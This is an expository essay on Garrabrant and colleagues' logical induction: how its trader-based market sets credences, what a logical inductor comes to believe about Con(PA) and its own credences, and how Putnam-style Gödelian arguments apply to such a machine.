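Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for each input n, and F proves for each n that exactly one of the sentences "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" is true. The process does not settle which one is true until long after day n. On day n, the machine prices the three sentences at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2.

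A trader sells one share of each of the three sentences and receives $1.20. If exactly one sentence is true, the trader pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents, whichever one it is. But at first, all three are true in some plausible worlds, where the trader owes $3 and so loses $1.80. It therefore stops trading until exactly one of the three is true in every plausible world. Then it looks for another input whose prices add up to $1.20 or more and repeats the trade.

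After k completed rounds, the trader has gained at least 20k cents, and its holdings have never been worth less than −$1.80. If the prices added up to 1.2 or more on infinitely many days, it would exploit the market. In a logical inductor, this can therefore happen on only finitely many days. The same argument works for 1.01, and a trader that buys all three shares can profit when the total is too low, so the total must approach 1. (To meet the continuity requirement, the trader can phase in its orders, selling nothing at a total of 1.1, half a share of each at 1.15 and a full share at 1.2.)

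Gaifman's conditions for a finite stock of sentences require credences to add up only once the stock contains a proof that they should. A logical inductor learns to make them add up before the deductive process has released anything about a particular input, because it has already lost money on earlier inputs. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result for other relationships between sentences. For example, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven credences eventually add up to about 3, even while it remains unclear which three are true.

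### How the algorithm sets prices

It is not obvious that any program can meet the criterion, because there are infinitely many traders and each responds to the prices. The algorithm deals with this in three steps.

1. **Budgets.** The algorithm lists every efficient trader by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. If the program runs over the limit, it makes no trade that day. Each trader has copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The algorithm scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world.
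2. **One firm.** The algorithm combines all the copies into a single firm. The copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 1/2^(k+b), which keeps the firm's total possible loss to $2. If any trader exploited the market, so would one of its copies, and the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains. The firm would then exploit the market too.
3. **Prices.** On day n, the algorithm finds prices at which the firm's trades gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. Over all days, the firm gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. It therefore does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

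To see why suitable prices exist, suppose we adjust each price by the number of shares the firm would trade. If it would buy half a share, the price rises by $0.50, and if it would sell half a share, the price falls by $0.50, but the price always stays between $0 and $1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm can only buy at $1 or sell at $0, and neither trade can make a profit.

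For example, suppose the firm's order for a single sentence is 2 − 5p shares at price p, where a negative number means selling. The firm buys half a share at 0.3, sells half a share at 0.5 and does nothing at 0.4, so the price is 0.4. In general, the exact fixed point may not be a fraction, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices that are close enough.

The search would fail without continuity. If the firm bought one share at any price below 0.5 and sold one at any price of 0.5 or above, it could profit at every price.

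The pricing step doesn't check which sentences are true. Proofs affect the prices only through the firm, since traders that bet against a theorem run out of money and those that bet on it can make larger bets. The algorithm also doesn't need to interpret the sentences. In effect, the deductive process supplies facts such as "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true", and the algorithm learns everything else from which bets succeed.

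### Convergence and learning ahead of proof

A logical inductor's credence in each sentence converges. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time without ever holding more than one share. Unlike a logical inductor's credences, those of a Bayesian machine can keep moving back and forth forever in response to a well-chosen series of proofs.

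The limiting credences are coherent. If the credence in a theorem settled at 0.9, a trader could wait until the deductive process proved the theorem and then gain about 10 cents a day by buying a share each day. Similar trades force the credences in incompatible sentences to add up correctly. Demski's method of drawing random sentences also has coherent limits, but a logical inductor can also learn patterns before proofs are available.

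Suppose an efficient program writes down one theorem each day, and the proofs soon become far too long for the deductive process to keep up. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the logical inductor's credence on day n in the n-th theorem still approaches 1, however far the deductive process falls behind. If the credence were 0.9 or lower for infinitely many of these theorems, a trader could buy a share in one, wait for its proof, make a profit of at least 10 cents, and repeat with another. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

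A logical inductor comes to expect that the slow program's next output will be 0, 1 or 2. This is close to Pólya's plausible reasoning, but it applies to new instances rather than to general laws. If F does not prove that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, the inductor's credence in that general statement has a limit below 1.

Many sequences of sentences mix truths and falsehoods unpredictably. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of digits of π at positions that grow extremely fast. The positions must grow fast because a program can compute the n-th digit in time polynomial in n, so a trader would know that digit by day n. For much more remote digits, the credence that a digit is 7 approaches 0.1 and stays near there until the machine can work out the digit. If the price stayed at 0.15, a trader could sell shares in a thousand such claims for $150 and expect to pay out about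 $100.

This assumes that no efficient rule picks out positions where 7 is more or less common than usual. If there were one, a trader could use it and the prices would come to reflect it. This gives an answer to Savage's question about betting on a remote digit of π. The machine need not compute the digit before betting. Until it does, its credence should match the best frequency it can find efficiently.

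Logical inductors are also well calibrated, in the sense that in the long run about 80% of the decidable sentences to which they give a credence near 0.8 are true, provided this proportion converges. It may not converge if, for example, the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where each group has its own remote digit of π and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false otherwise. A credence of 0.5 in each sentence is sensible, but if the sentences in the group of 1,000 turn out to be true, then at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true.

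### The practical limits

Nobody could use this algorithm for serious mathematics. "Logical Induction" calls it "ultimately impractical", mainly because it finds prices by brute force. To check a list of prices for 100 sentences, it may have to consider 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of truth values, or about 10³⁰. The paper opens with the question of how much Yitang Zhang's theorem on the gaps between primes should raise our confidence that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The algorithm would eventually produce credences for this conjecture, but too slowly to be useful.

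Correcting a mistake may also take an enormous number of days. Suppose the trader that sells sets of three shares is number 10 on the algorithm's list. Its copy with a budget of $2 has a weight of 1/4,096. The firm gains less than $1 overall and loses at most $2 on its other copies, so this copy can gain at most $3 × 4,096 = $12,288. At 20 cents a round, that allows about 61,000 rounds. If the trader is number 1,000, the same calculation allows more than 10³⁰² rounds.

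Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no logical inductor over a system like PA has a computable rate of convergence, though a cleverer design might be faster. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence, a day after which its credence would stay above 0.9 if it were a theorem, and similar days for 0.99, 0.999 and so on. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching both for a proof and for a credence that was too low after one of these days. If the sentence is not a theorem, its credence has a limit below 1, so the second search would eventually succeed. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, so no program can compute these days.

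*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* objects to limit-computable probabilities in general for this kind of reason. Statisticians also rely on results about ever larger samples, but they often know how quickly their estimates improve. The objection applies to the limiting credences of a logical inductor. It has less force against the results about learning ahead of proof, because these concern the credences the machine actually has on day n. However, those results also hold only from some unknown day onwards.

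The criterion places no restriction on any particular day. If we set all of a logical inductor's credences to 0 on day 23, or on each of the first billion days, it is still a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit from finitely many bad days. So being a logical inductor does not by itself justify a machine's credence in Con(F) today. We would also need to know how the machine arrived at that credence, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* describes how the algorithm updates its credences as "not very transparent".

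### Later work

The algorithm also cannot concentrate on a question that someone wants answered, such as Goldbach's conjecture. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) develops a related theory for agents that have to make decisions, including bets on digits of π. Roughly, such an agent must test, infinitely often, each efficiently computable hypothesis about how to act, and follow those that yield the rewards they predict.

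Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests using logical induction when programs can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove in PA that the other will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate, by a result closely related to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. But when FairBot meets an unfamiliar program, it either finds a proof or does not, much like the machine in Lucas's argument. Levine points out that a logical inductor could instead assign a credence to the claim that the other program will cooperate. This seems a natural use of the idea, though the logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about a single encounter.

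Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that logical induction ignores the relationship between a general sentence and its instances. The objection is only partly right. F proves that if 3 has a property then some number has it, so the limiting credence in "some number has the property" is at least as high as the limiting credence in any instance. But logical induction does not satisfy the Gaifman condition, which no program could satisfy even in the limit.

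In another proposed market, a share is a place in a game. If I hold a share in "every number has property A", my opponent names some numbers, and I win $1 if they all have it. This ties a general sentence directly to its instances, but the price may not reflect how likely the sentence is to be true. A share in Con(F) would be valuable if no opponent could find a contradiction in F, even if there was one.

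Their other main objection is that a logical inductor depends on a particular formal system and gives no reason to believe that system. They would prefer a formal system to earn its credibility by making money in the market. The criticism is fair, because a logical inductor over PA ends up with a credence of 1 in every axiom of PA simply because the deductive process releases them as theorems. It would do the same for the axioms of any other system it was given.

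## What a logical inductor believes about consistency and about itself

If PA is consistent, the deductive process behind a logical inductor over PA never outputs Con(PA), so the theorems alone do not determine the inductor's credence in that sentence.

A machine might also need confidence in more than the consistency of PA. "Its own consistency" could mean any of these:

- The system that supplies its theorems proves no contradiction.
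- Its credences obey the laws of probability.
- Its future credences are reliable.

A machine can be confident about one of these and doubtful about another.

### Contradictions of limited length

Garrabrant and colleagues consider weaker versions of Con(PA) that cover only proofs up to a certain length. The sentence "no proof of a contradiction in PA has k symbols or fewer" concerns finitely many strings, so PA can prove it if it is true. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, a logical inductor's credence on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer approaches 1 as n grows.

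The function f can grow extremely fast. If f(n) is 10^(10^n), the sentence for day 3 already covers proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. No machine could check them all, but a program can write down the n-th sentence quickly, because the sentence contains a description of f rather than the digits of f(n). Each sentence is a theorem of PA, although its proof may be enormous. A logical inductor can therefore come to believe these sentences before it has proofs of them, as it does with other efficiently listed theorems.

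The same result holds for any other consistent formal system, including systems much stronger than PA. ZFC, the usual axioms for set theory, proves Con(PA). PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, but it can check whether any given string is a proof in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor over PA therefore becomes confident that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols.

Garrabrant and colleagues call these two results unimpressive on their own, since they also hold for the rule that trusts until refuted. The inductor differs from that rule in how it treats inconsistent systems. Suppose an efficient program writes down one inconsistent system each day. PA proves each one inconsistent, because it can check the derivation of a contradiction. The inductor's credence on day n that the n-th system is consistent therefore approaches 0, even if the shortest derivation is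 far too long for anyone to find by then.

For example, suppose the n-th system is PA plus the axiom that the slow program, which always outputs 0, 1 or 2, outputs 3 on input n. Running the program would expose the contradiction, but this may take 10^(10^n) steps. After a thousand derivations without a contradiction, the trusting rule has a credence above 0.999 that the system is consistent. A logical inductor eventually gives each new system a credence near 0 of being consistent on the day it appears, because earlier systems of this kind have all turned out to be inconsistent.

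A logical inductor can also give intermediate credences. Suppose the added axiom is that a certain very remote digit of π is 7. If the digit is 7, the axiom is already a theorem of PA and adds nothing. Otherwise, calculating the digit leads to a contradiction, and we can choose f(n) large enough to cover the calculation. As long as no efficient rule predicts these digits, the inductor's credence that the n-th system has no contradiction within f(n) symbols approaches 0.1, the same credence a sensible mathematician would give.

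### The limiting credence in Con(PA)

Con(PA) itself covers proofs of every length. If PA's axioms are true, PA neither proves nor refutes it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's credence in any such sentence approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1, which is how a logical inductor meets the requirement of non-dogmatism.

To see why, suppose the credence in Con(PA) approached 1, so that the price of "not Con(PA)" approached 0. A trader with one dollar could buy a share of "not Con(PA)" when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. After k purchases, the trader would have k shares, bought for less than a dollar in total. PA does not prove Con(PA), so on every day there is a plausible world in which PA is inconsistent, and in that world the shares are worth k dollars. Since k would grow without limit, the trader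 would exploit the market. A trader that bought shares of Con(PA) in the same way would exploit any market in which the credence in Con(PA) approached 0.

If PA is consistent, the first of these traders never receives any money. Its gains exist only in worlds where PA has a contradiction, and they count because the deductive process never rules those worlds out.

A world that remains plausible forever corresponds to a model of PA. If Con(PA) is false in that model, the model is nonstandard, and the "proof" of a contradiction has a code larger than every standard natural number. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, describes coherent credences over PA as uncertainty about which model is the "true" natural numbers. The theorems of PA are true in all its models, so they provide no evidence against the nonstandard ones.

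We cannot use the language of arithmetic to tell the machine to ignore the extra elements, because no formula is true of exactly the ordinary numbers in a nonstandard model. If one were, zero would satisfy it, and so would the next number after any number that satisfied it. By PA's induction axioms, every element would then satisfy it, including the extra ones.

This limits what the machine can learn by searching for contradictions. The searches in the reply from credence counted as evidence because the machine thought they might well expose a contradiction if there was one. A logical inductor eventually expects every search of computable length to find nothing. Suppose its credence is 0.97 in Con(PA) and 0.9999 in the claim that PA has no contradiction within f(n) symbols. If it then completes the search and finds no contradiction, Bayes' rule raises its credence in Con(PA) only to 0.97/0.9999,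 or about 0.9701, because nearly all of its doubt was already about longer proofs.

The limit could still be very close to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if PA does not refute a sentence, its limiting credence is at least C × 2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a positive constant that depends on the inductor. If κ is 1,000 for "not Con(PA)", this minimum is about C × 10⁻³⁰¹. But they point out that their results do not guarantee a high credence in Con(PA). My figure of 0.97 is only an example, and anyone who gives the reply from credence needs a further reason to expect a figure like it.

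### Whether the doubt is a defect

A person who simply believes that PA is consistent seems to do better than the inductor. If PA is consistent, that person is right, while the inductor never becomes certain of it.

For many purposes the difference is small. If the person and the inductor bet on whether a search of f(n) steps will find a contradiction in PA, they will eventually offer almost the same odds. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result for any program that never stops. The inductor may never become certain that the program runs forever, but its credence on day n that the program stops within f(n) steps approaches 0 as n grows. The person and the inductor disagree only about bets with no time limit, and if PA is consistent, a bet that it is inconsistent never pays out.

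But the difference matters for the Gödelian argument, which is about the general sentence. The obvious remedy is to add Con(PA) to the theorems that the inductor receives. This does not require a new machine, because the old inductor's credences conditional on Con(PA) already form a logical inductor over the enlarged system. In Yuan's picture, conditioning removes the models in which PA is inconsistent. The credences in Con(PA) and in PA's Gödel sentence then become 1. However, the enlarged system does not prove its own consistency, so the limiting credence in that system's consistency is below 1. Lucas made the same point about machines that receive their Gödel sentences as axioms.

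Repeating the step does not drive a logical inductor's credence to 0. Let PA₁ be PA with Con(PA) added, PA₂ be PA₁ with Con(PA₁) added, and so on. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can list some sentences that are jointly consistent with PA, the limiting credence that the first n are all true stays above some fixed positive number, however large n is. The limiting credences in the consistency of PA₁, PA₂ and so on therefore level off above 0. They cannot keep shrinking by 3% at each step, which would take them below 0.05 after a hundred steps and eventually towards 0. Far enough along, the inductor is almost certain that the next system is consistent if the current one is.

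A more serious problem is that a logical inductor can be conditioned just as well on "not Con(PA)", which is also consistent with PA. It then becomes certain that PA is inconsistent, even though, for every computable f, its credence that PA has no contradiction within f(n) symbols approaches 1. No calculation ever refutes this belief, and no efficient trader exploits the inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* counts non-dogmatism as an advantage because it lets a reasoner condition on sentences it has not yet observed to be true. But the reasoner still needs a reason to condition on Con(PA) rather than its negation, and the logical induction criterion does not provide one.

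Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor's uncertainty about consistency to that of a human philosopher, who might also bring up nonstandard numbers when asked about it. The comparison is a little generous to the inductor, because the philosopher can explain that the question was about ordinary numbers, whereas an inductor over PA has no sentence that draws the distinction. An inductor over ZFC has such a sentence and becomes certain of Con(PA), but it remains uncertain about Con(ZFC).

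The inductor could perhaps learn from people how to judge sentences that the deductive process eventually settles. In the comments on Yuan's post, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped to develop logical induction, considers a procedure that mathematicians might use to make accurate judgements before they have proofs. An efficient trader could presumably use the same procedure, and the inductor's credences would become at least as accurate. But a trader that buys Con(PA) on excellent human judgement never gets paid, and a trader that bets against it is still rich in some plausible worlds.

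If people are entitled to be more confident of Con(PA) than an inductor over PA is, they must have some basis other than the theorems of PA and the patterns among them. We don't yet know what that basis would be or whether a machine could have it too.

### Coherence and introspection

Even if PA is consistent, a logical inductor's credences are coherent only in the limit. On each day, the algorithm writes down a finite table of credences and gives 0 to every sentence not in the table, including infinitely many theorems. The table may also contain errors. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that, on day 17, has a credence of 0.12 in "A and B" but only 0.01 in B. Dividing the first by the second gives a credence of 12 in A given B, so their definition caps conditional credences at 1.

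The inductor learns what its own credences are. Suppose an efficient program lists sentences A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and consider the claim "on day n, the credence in Aₙ is between 0.6 and 0.8". On day n, the inductor's credence in this claim is close to 1 if its credence in Aₙ is inside the range by more than a small margin, and close to 0 if it is outside by more than that margin. The margin and the distance from 1 or 0 both shrink to 0 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues call this introspection.

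It works because a trader's trades on day n can depend on that day's price of Aₙ, which determines whether the claim is true. The deductive process can confirm the claim only later, by working through the inductor's calculations. If the inductor kept mispricing such claims, the trader would profit each time the process confirmed the right answer. The margin is necessary because trades must be continuous functions of prices, so they cannot change abruptly between 0.7999999 and 0.8000001. This matters most for paradoxical sentences about the inductor's own credences.

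Introspection does not guarantee coherence. An inductor could have accurate beliefs about its own credences even if they were incoherent, such as 0.12 in "A and B" and 0.01 in B.

Its beliefs about its final credences can also be odd. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, describes an inductor with an extra instruction to set all its credences to 0 forever if the theorems it receives turn out to be contradictory. If PA is consistent, this never happens, but PA cannot prove that it never happens. PA proves only that the final credence in "0 = 0" is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. So if the inductor's credence in Con(PA) is 0.97, its expected final credence in "0 = 0" is only 0.97, even though it is almost certain that 0 = 0.

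Garrabrant asked whether some other logical inductor over PA avoids this mismatch. A commenter suggested one that would respond to a contradiction by switching to an arbitrary consistent set of sentences, but then found a mistake in the argument for it.

### Trust in future credences

The mismatch disappears if we ask about a definite future day. For each day n, let f(n) be a later day, such as 2ⁿ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the difference between the inductor's credence in Aₙ on day n and the credence it expects to have on day f(n) approaches 0 as n grows. For example, if it assigns probability 1/2 to a later credence of 0.9 and 1/2 to a later credence of 0.3, its credence now should be about 0.6.

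Suppose instead that its credence in A is 0.6 but it expects its later credence to be 0.7. A trader can buy a share of A for 60 cents and sell, for 70 cents, a claim that pays the later price of A. On the later day, the trader sells the share at that price and uses the money to pay what it owes on the claim. It keeps 10 cents whatever the later price is.

The self-trust theorem is stronger. Roughly, the inductor's credence in A, conditional on its later credence in A being above p, is at least p. Suppose its credence in A is 0.2, and its credence that it will later be more than 95% confident of A is 0.1. Its credence that A is true and that it will later be this confident should then be at least 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. In effect, the inductor treats its later credences as those of a better-informed expert. As with introspection, the theorem applies to efficiently listed sequences of sentences,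 with an error that approaches 0. It also uses a slightly blurred threshold, because the exact version fails for paradoxical sentences.

A consistent formal system cannot trust its own proofs in a similar way. Suppose PA proved "if PA proves A, then A" for every sentence A. It would then prove "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since PA refutes 0 = 1, it would also prove that PA does not prove 0 = 1. That statement amounts to Con(PA), which PA does not prove if it is consistent.

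Self-trust does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because it relates the inductor's present credences to its future ones without implying that either are correct. The inductor over PA with "not Con(PA)" added also satisfies the self-trust theorem. It expects to remain almost certain that PA is inconsistent and treats that future certainty as reliable, but if PA is consistent, the inductor is wrong. A proof of soundness would have to rule out such cases.

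An inductor also cannot use self-trust to become more confident of Con(PA). If its credence is 0.97 but it expects further thought to raise this to 0.99 on average, its credence should already be about 0.99. Penrose's mathematician relies on the much stronger claim that their methods lead only to truths.

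## Gödel sentences about credences: Putnam's argument and the replies

A logical inductor's doubts about Con(PA) come from what PA fails to prove, so a stronger system can remove them. Diagonalisation also produces sentences about a machine's own credences. A stronger system does not remove these, because the new machine has new sentences of the same kind. Hilary Putnam had doubted that anyone can be sure of the consistency Lucas's argument needs, but he used such a sentence to build his own Gödelian argument in *Reflexive reflections* (Putnam 1985). He directed it at every way of justifying a belief, including inductive evidence. If he was right, a machine that uses credences instead of proofs is still open to a Gödelian argument.

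### Putnam's argument

Putnam considers a procedure P meant to capture all the beliefs people are justified in holding, whether reached by proof or by weighing evidence. Buechner (2020), in *Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

1. By diagonalisation, there is a mathematical sentence CL that is true if and only if P does not accept CL on any evidence. (Buechner calls it the Computational Liar.)
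2. If P accepts CL on some evidence, then CL is false, and P has endorsed a mathematical falsehood.
3. If P never accepts CL but does accept its negation, then CL is true, and P has again endorsed a falsehood.
4. So P goes wrong if it gives any verdict on CL. Anyone who is justified in accepting P as a correct account of justified belief must therefore be justified in believing that P gives no verdict on CL.
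5. If P gives no verdict on CL, it does not accept CL, so CL is true. Anyone who is justified in accepting P is therefore justified in believing CL.
6. But P is supposed to capture every justified belief, so P accepts CL. Then CL is false, and P is not correct after all.

Putnam concludes that nobody can be justified in accepting any such P as a complete and correct account of their own reasoning. Accepting P gives someone grounds for a belief that P cannot produce, so human reason seems able to go beyond any formal description of it. Gödel made a similar claim in 1951, but about mathematical certitude rather than justification. Putnam's conclusion leaves open the possibility that people do in fact reason as some P prescribes.

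Putnam's argument avoids a mistake he found in Penrose's. Penrose overlooked that a program that reproduces human mathematics might be too long for anyone to read, in which case nobody could see that it is consistent. Putnam's argument only concerns what would follow if someone were justified in accepting P, so the length of P does not matter. P also does not have to be a program, as long as it can be defined mathematically.

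Putnam also gives a version for procedures that assign degrees of confirmation, and this is the version that threatens the reply from credence. In a note that Buechner quotes, he replaces "is justified" with "has instance confirmation greater than .5". CL then states that P never gives CL a degree of confirmation above 0.5.

### The knower paradox

Putnam took the idea from a paradox about knowledge that the philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a short derivation in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (2025). We add a symbol for "I know that" to the language of arithmetic and adopt the principle that whatever I know is true. Diagonalisation gives a sentence N that is provably equivalent to "I do not know N".

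1. Suppose I know N. Then N is true, so I do not know N, which contradicts the supposition.
2. So I do not know N. But that is equivalent to N, so I have proved N.
3. My premises were the axioms of PA and the principle that whatever I know is true. I know these, so by following the proof I come to know N.
4. That contradicts the conclusion that I do not know N.

The premises are modest. In Montague's version, the knower knows the axioms of logic, knows B whenever they know both A and "A implies B", and knows that whatever they know is true. The derivation does not require that a program can list what the knower knows.

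Putnam's CL has "P accepts" where N has "I know". But a justified belief can be false, so he cannot use the principle that whatever P accepts is true. He relies instead on step 4, which requires anyone who accepts P to believe that P makes no error on CL.

That requirement is plausible when accepting a falsehood counts as an error, but less plausible for credences. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.6 has not reasoned badly if the day stays dry, and it is not obvious that P reasons badly if it once gives a credence of 0.6 to a false sentence. We can see what happens by building the sentence for a logical inductor.

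### A sentence the inductor cannot believe and be right

Take a logical inductor over PA, and let U be a sentence for which PA proves:

U if and only if, on every day, the inductor's price for U is at most one half.

A finite calculation gives the price on any particular day, so U is a Π1 sentence, like Con(PA). I assume that the axioms of PA are true.

If the price of U rises above one half on some day, then U is false. PA can verify the calculation of that day's price, so it refutes U. Since the inductor's limiting credences are coherent, the price of U then converges to 0, which corrects the earlier overpricing.

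Now suppose the price never rises above one half. Then U is true. If PA proved U, the price would approach 1 and so rise above one half. PA therefore does not prove U, and it does not refute U either, because U is true. So U is undecidable in PA, and by non-dogmatism its price approaches a limit above 0 and no higher than one half.

The logical induction criterion does not rule out the first possibility. If the price of U is 0.6, a trader who sells shares is certain to profit, but the criterion forbids only unlimited profits, and this opportunity soon disappears because the price falls to near 0 and stays there. An inductor with an extra instruction to price its own U at $1 on the first day would still be a logical inductor, and its U would be false.

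If the price never passes one half, U is a true sentence that the machine never believes, which seems to be what Lucas needs. But although someone who knows that PA is consistent can infer its Gödel sentence, they cannot infer from consistency whether the price of U will ever pass one half. They would have to study the inductor's prices. If the price of U had stayed near 0.3 for a million days, they might reasonably be confident of U, but a different machine could become just as confident by studying the same prices.

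The inductor can come very close to believing U. If U is true, the inductor treats it much as it treats Con(PA). For any computable function f, its credence on day n that the price will stay at or below one half up to day f(n) approaches 1 as n grows. But its credence that the price will stay there forever never exceeds one half.

The threshold need not be one half. If it is 0.99, the inductor may have a credence of 0.98 in its sentence and be right, so this is not much of a blind spot. A low threshold may leave the inductor with a small credence in a truth, but if the threshold is low enough, the sentence is false. To see why, let U(k) state that its own price never exceeds 1/2ᵏ, and suppose U(k) is true. Then PA does not refute it, so its limiting price is at least C × 2^(−κ), where C is a positive constant and κ is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints U(k). That program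 needs little more than a description of k, which takes at most about 2 log₂ k bits plus a constant, so the limiting price is at least a constant times 1/k². For large k, this is far more than 1/2ᵏ, so the price must exceed 1/2ᵏ on some day, which contradicts the supposition that U(k) is true.

We can now return to Putnam's step 4. Consider an inductor over ZFC. ZFC can prove that, if ZFC is consistent, the inductor's algorithm yields a logical inductor. So in the limit, the inductor's credence that its own program is a logical inductor is at least as high as its credence in Con(ZFC), which we can suppose is 0.97, while its credence in its own U is at most one half. These credences do not conflict, because an inductor that overprices U for a few days is still a logical inductor. A machine can therefore have a description of its own program and be confident that the program meets a demanding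 standard, without being confident that it will avoid the trap in U.

Putnam could answer that a credence above one half in U is not ordinary bad luck, because the machine could have foreseen that such a credence would make U false. That is true, and it is a reason to keep the credence at or below one half. But to restore the contradiction, he would need a standard of good reasoning that forbids even a single credence of 0.51 in a falsehood, and I can't think of a sensible standard that strict.

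### Sentences with a date

Garrabrant and colleagues study a sequence of sentences in which the n-th is equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.8". Their Paradox Resistance theorem states that the price of the n-th sentence on day n approaches 0.8 as n grows. The same holds if 0.8 is replaced by any other fraction strictly between 0 and 1.

To see why, suppose the price were 0.7 on infinitely many of these days. The sentences for those days would all be true, so a trader could buy a share for 70 cents each time and gain 30 cents once the deductive process confirmed the sentence. If the price were 0.9 on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be false, and a trader could sell a share for 90 cents each time and never pay anything out. Either way the profits would be unlimited, so the price has to approach 0.8.

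A trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, which limits what it can gain from a price just below 0.8. At 0.799999 the sentence is true and a share is worth $1, but a trader that buys shares at that price will buy almost as many at 0.800001, where they are worthless. Eventually the price is so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can exploit which side it is on. The proportion of true sentences among the first n repeatedly returns to about 80%, so a price of 80 cents is fair.

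Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner asking how likely you think it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". If you grow confident either way, you have reason to doubt your answer, so your credence ends up so close to 80% that you cannot tell what the scanner will show.

The dated sentences are easier for an inductor than U, because a calculation settles each of them soon after its day. Traders therefore have endless chances to profit from the same mistake. The inductor's credence in each dated sentence also eventually goes to 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. U is only one sentence, and if it is true, no calculation in PA ever settles it.

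### Certainty about approximate values

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had already used approximation to avoid this kind of paradox. They worked on the problem at a workshop, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Instead of defining truth, they add a symbol P for the probability of sentences, including sentences that contain P, and look for coherent probabilities that give accurate information about themselves.

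The system's information about its own probabilities cannot be exact. Let Q be equivalent to "P(Q) is below one half", and suppose the system is certain of the exact value of P(Q). If that value is below one half, the system is certain that Q is true, so P(Q) should be 1. If it is one half or more, the system is certain that Q is false, so P(Q) should be 0. Both cases contradict the value P(Q) was assumed to have.

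They therefore ask for certainty only about approximate values. For all fractions a and b, *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* discusses the condition in this form:

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

Now P(Q) can be exactly one half. The system is certain that P(Q) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower interval around one half, but it is not certain whether P(Q) is below one half. It gives that claim a probability of one half, which is consistent because the claim is equivalent to Q. A value of 0.3 is still impossible, because the system would then be certain that P(Q) lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and therefore certain of Q.

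Christiano and his colleagues proved that coherent probabilities with this property exist, but their proof gives no way to compute them. A logical inductor gets a similar result with computable credences by being slightly wrong each day.

A version of Gödel's second theorem applies when we ask whether the system can believe that it has this property. The condition above describes P from outside, but one can also write an inner reflection condition, in the system's own language, so that P assigns it a probability. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows that if P meets the outer condition, it cannot assign any positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and meets an inner one.

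Another approach is to change how we state such conditions. *How to express self-referential probability* builds on Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which some self-referential sentences are neither true nor false. It proposes that introspection should apply when it is *true* that a sentence has a certain probability. For a paradoxical sentence there may be no such truth, and then introspection doesn't apply. This seems reasonable for an account of what "probability" means, but it is of little use for U, because the inductor's price on a given day is a definite number, so a sentence about that price is either true or false.

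### Whether people are better off

Lucas's opponents noticed early that there are similar sentences for people. Whiteley, in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas with the same title, called his argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Whiteley's example as "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he is inconsistent. If he does not, there is a truth that everyone else can assert and he cannot.

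The version for credences is "Lucas never has a credence above one half in this sentence". If his credence ever rises above one half, the sentence is false. Otherwise it is true, and he never believes it. His friends may be quite sure of it after watching him think the problem through and refuse to commit himself. Lucas is in the same position with this sentence as the inductor is with U.

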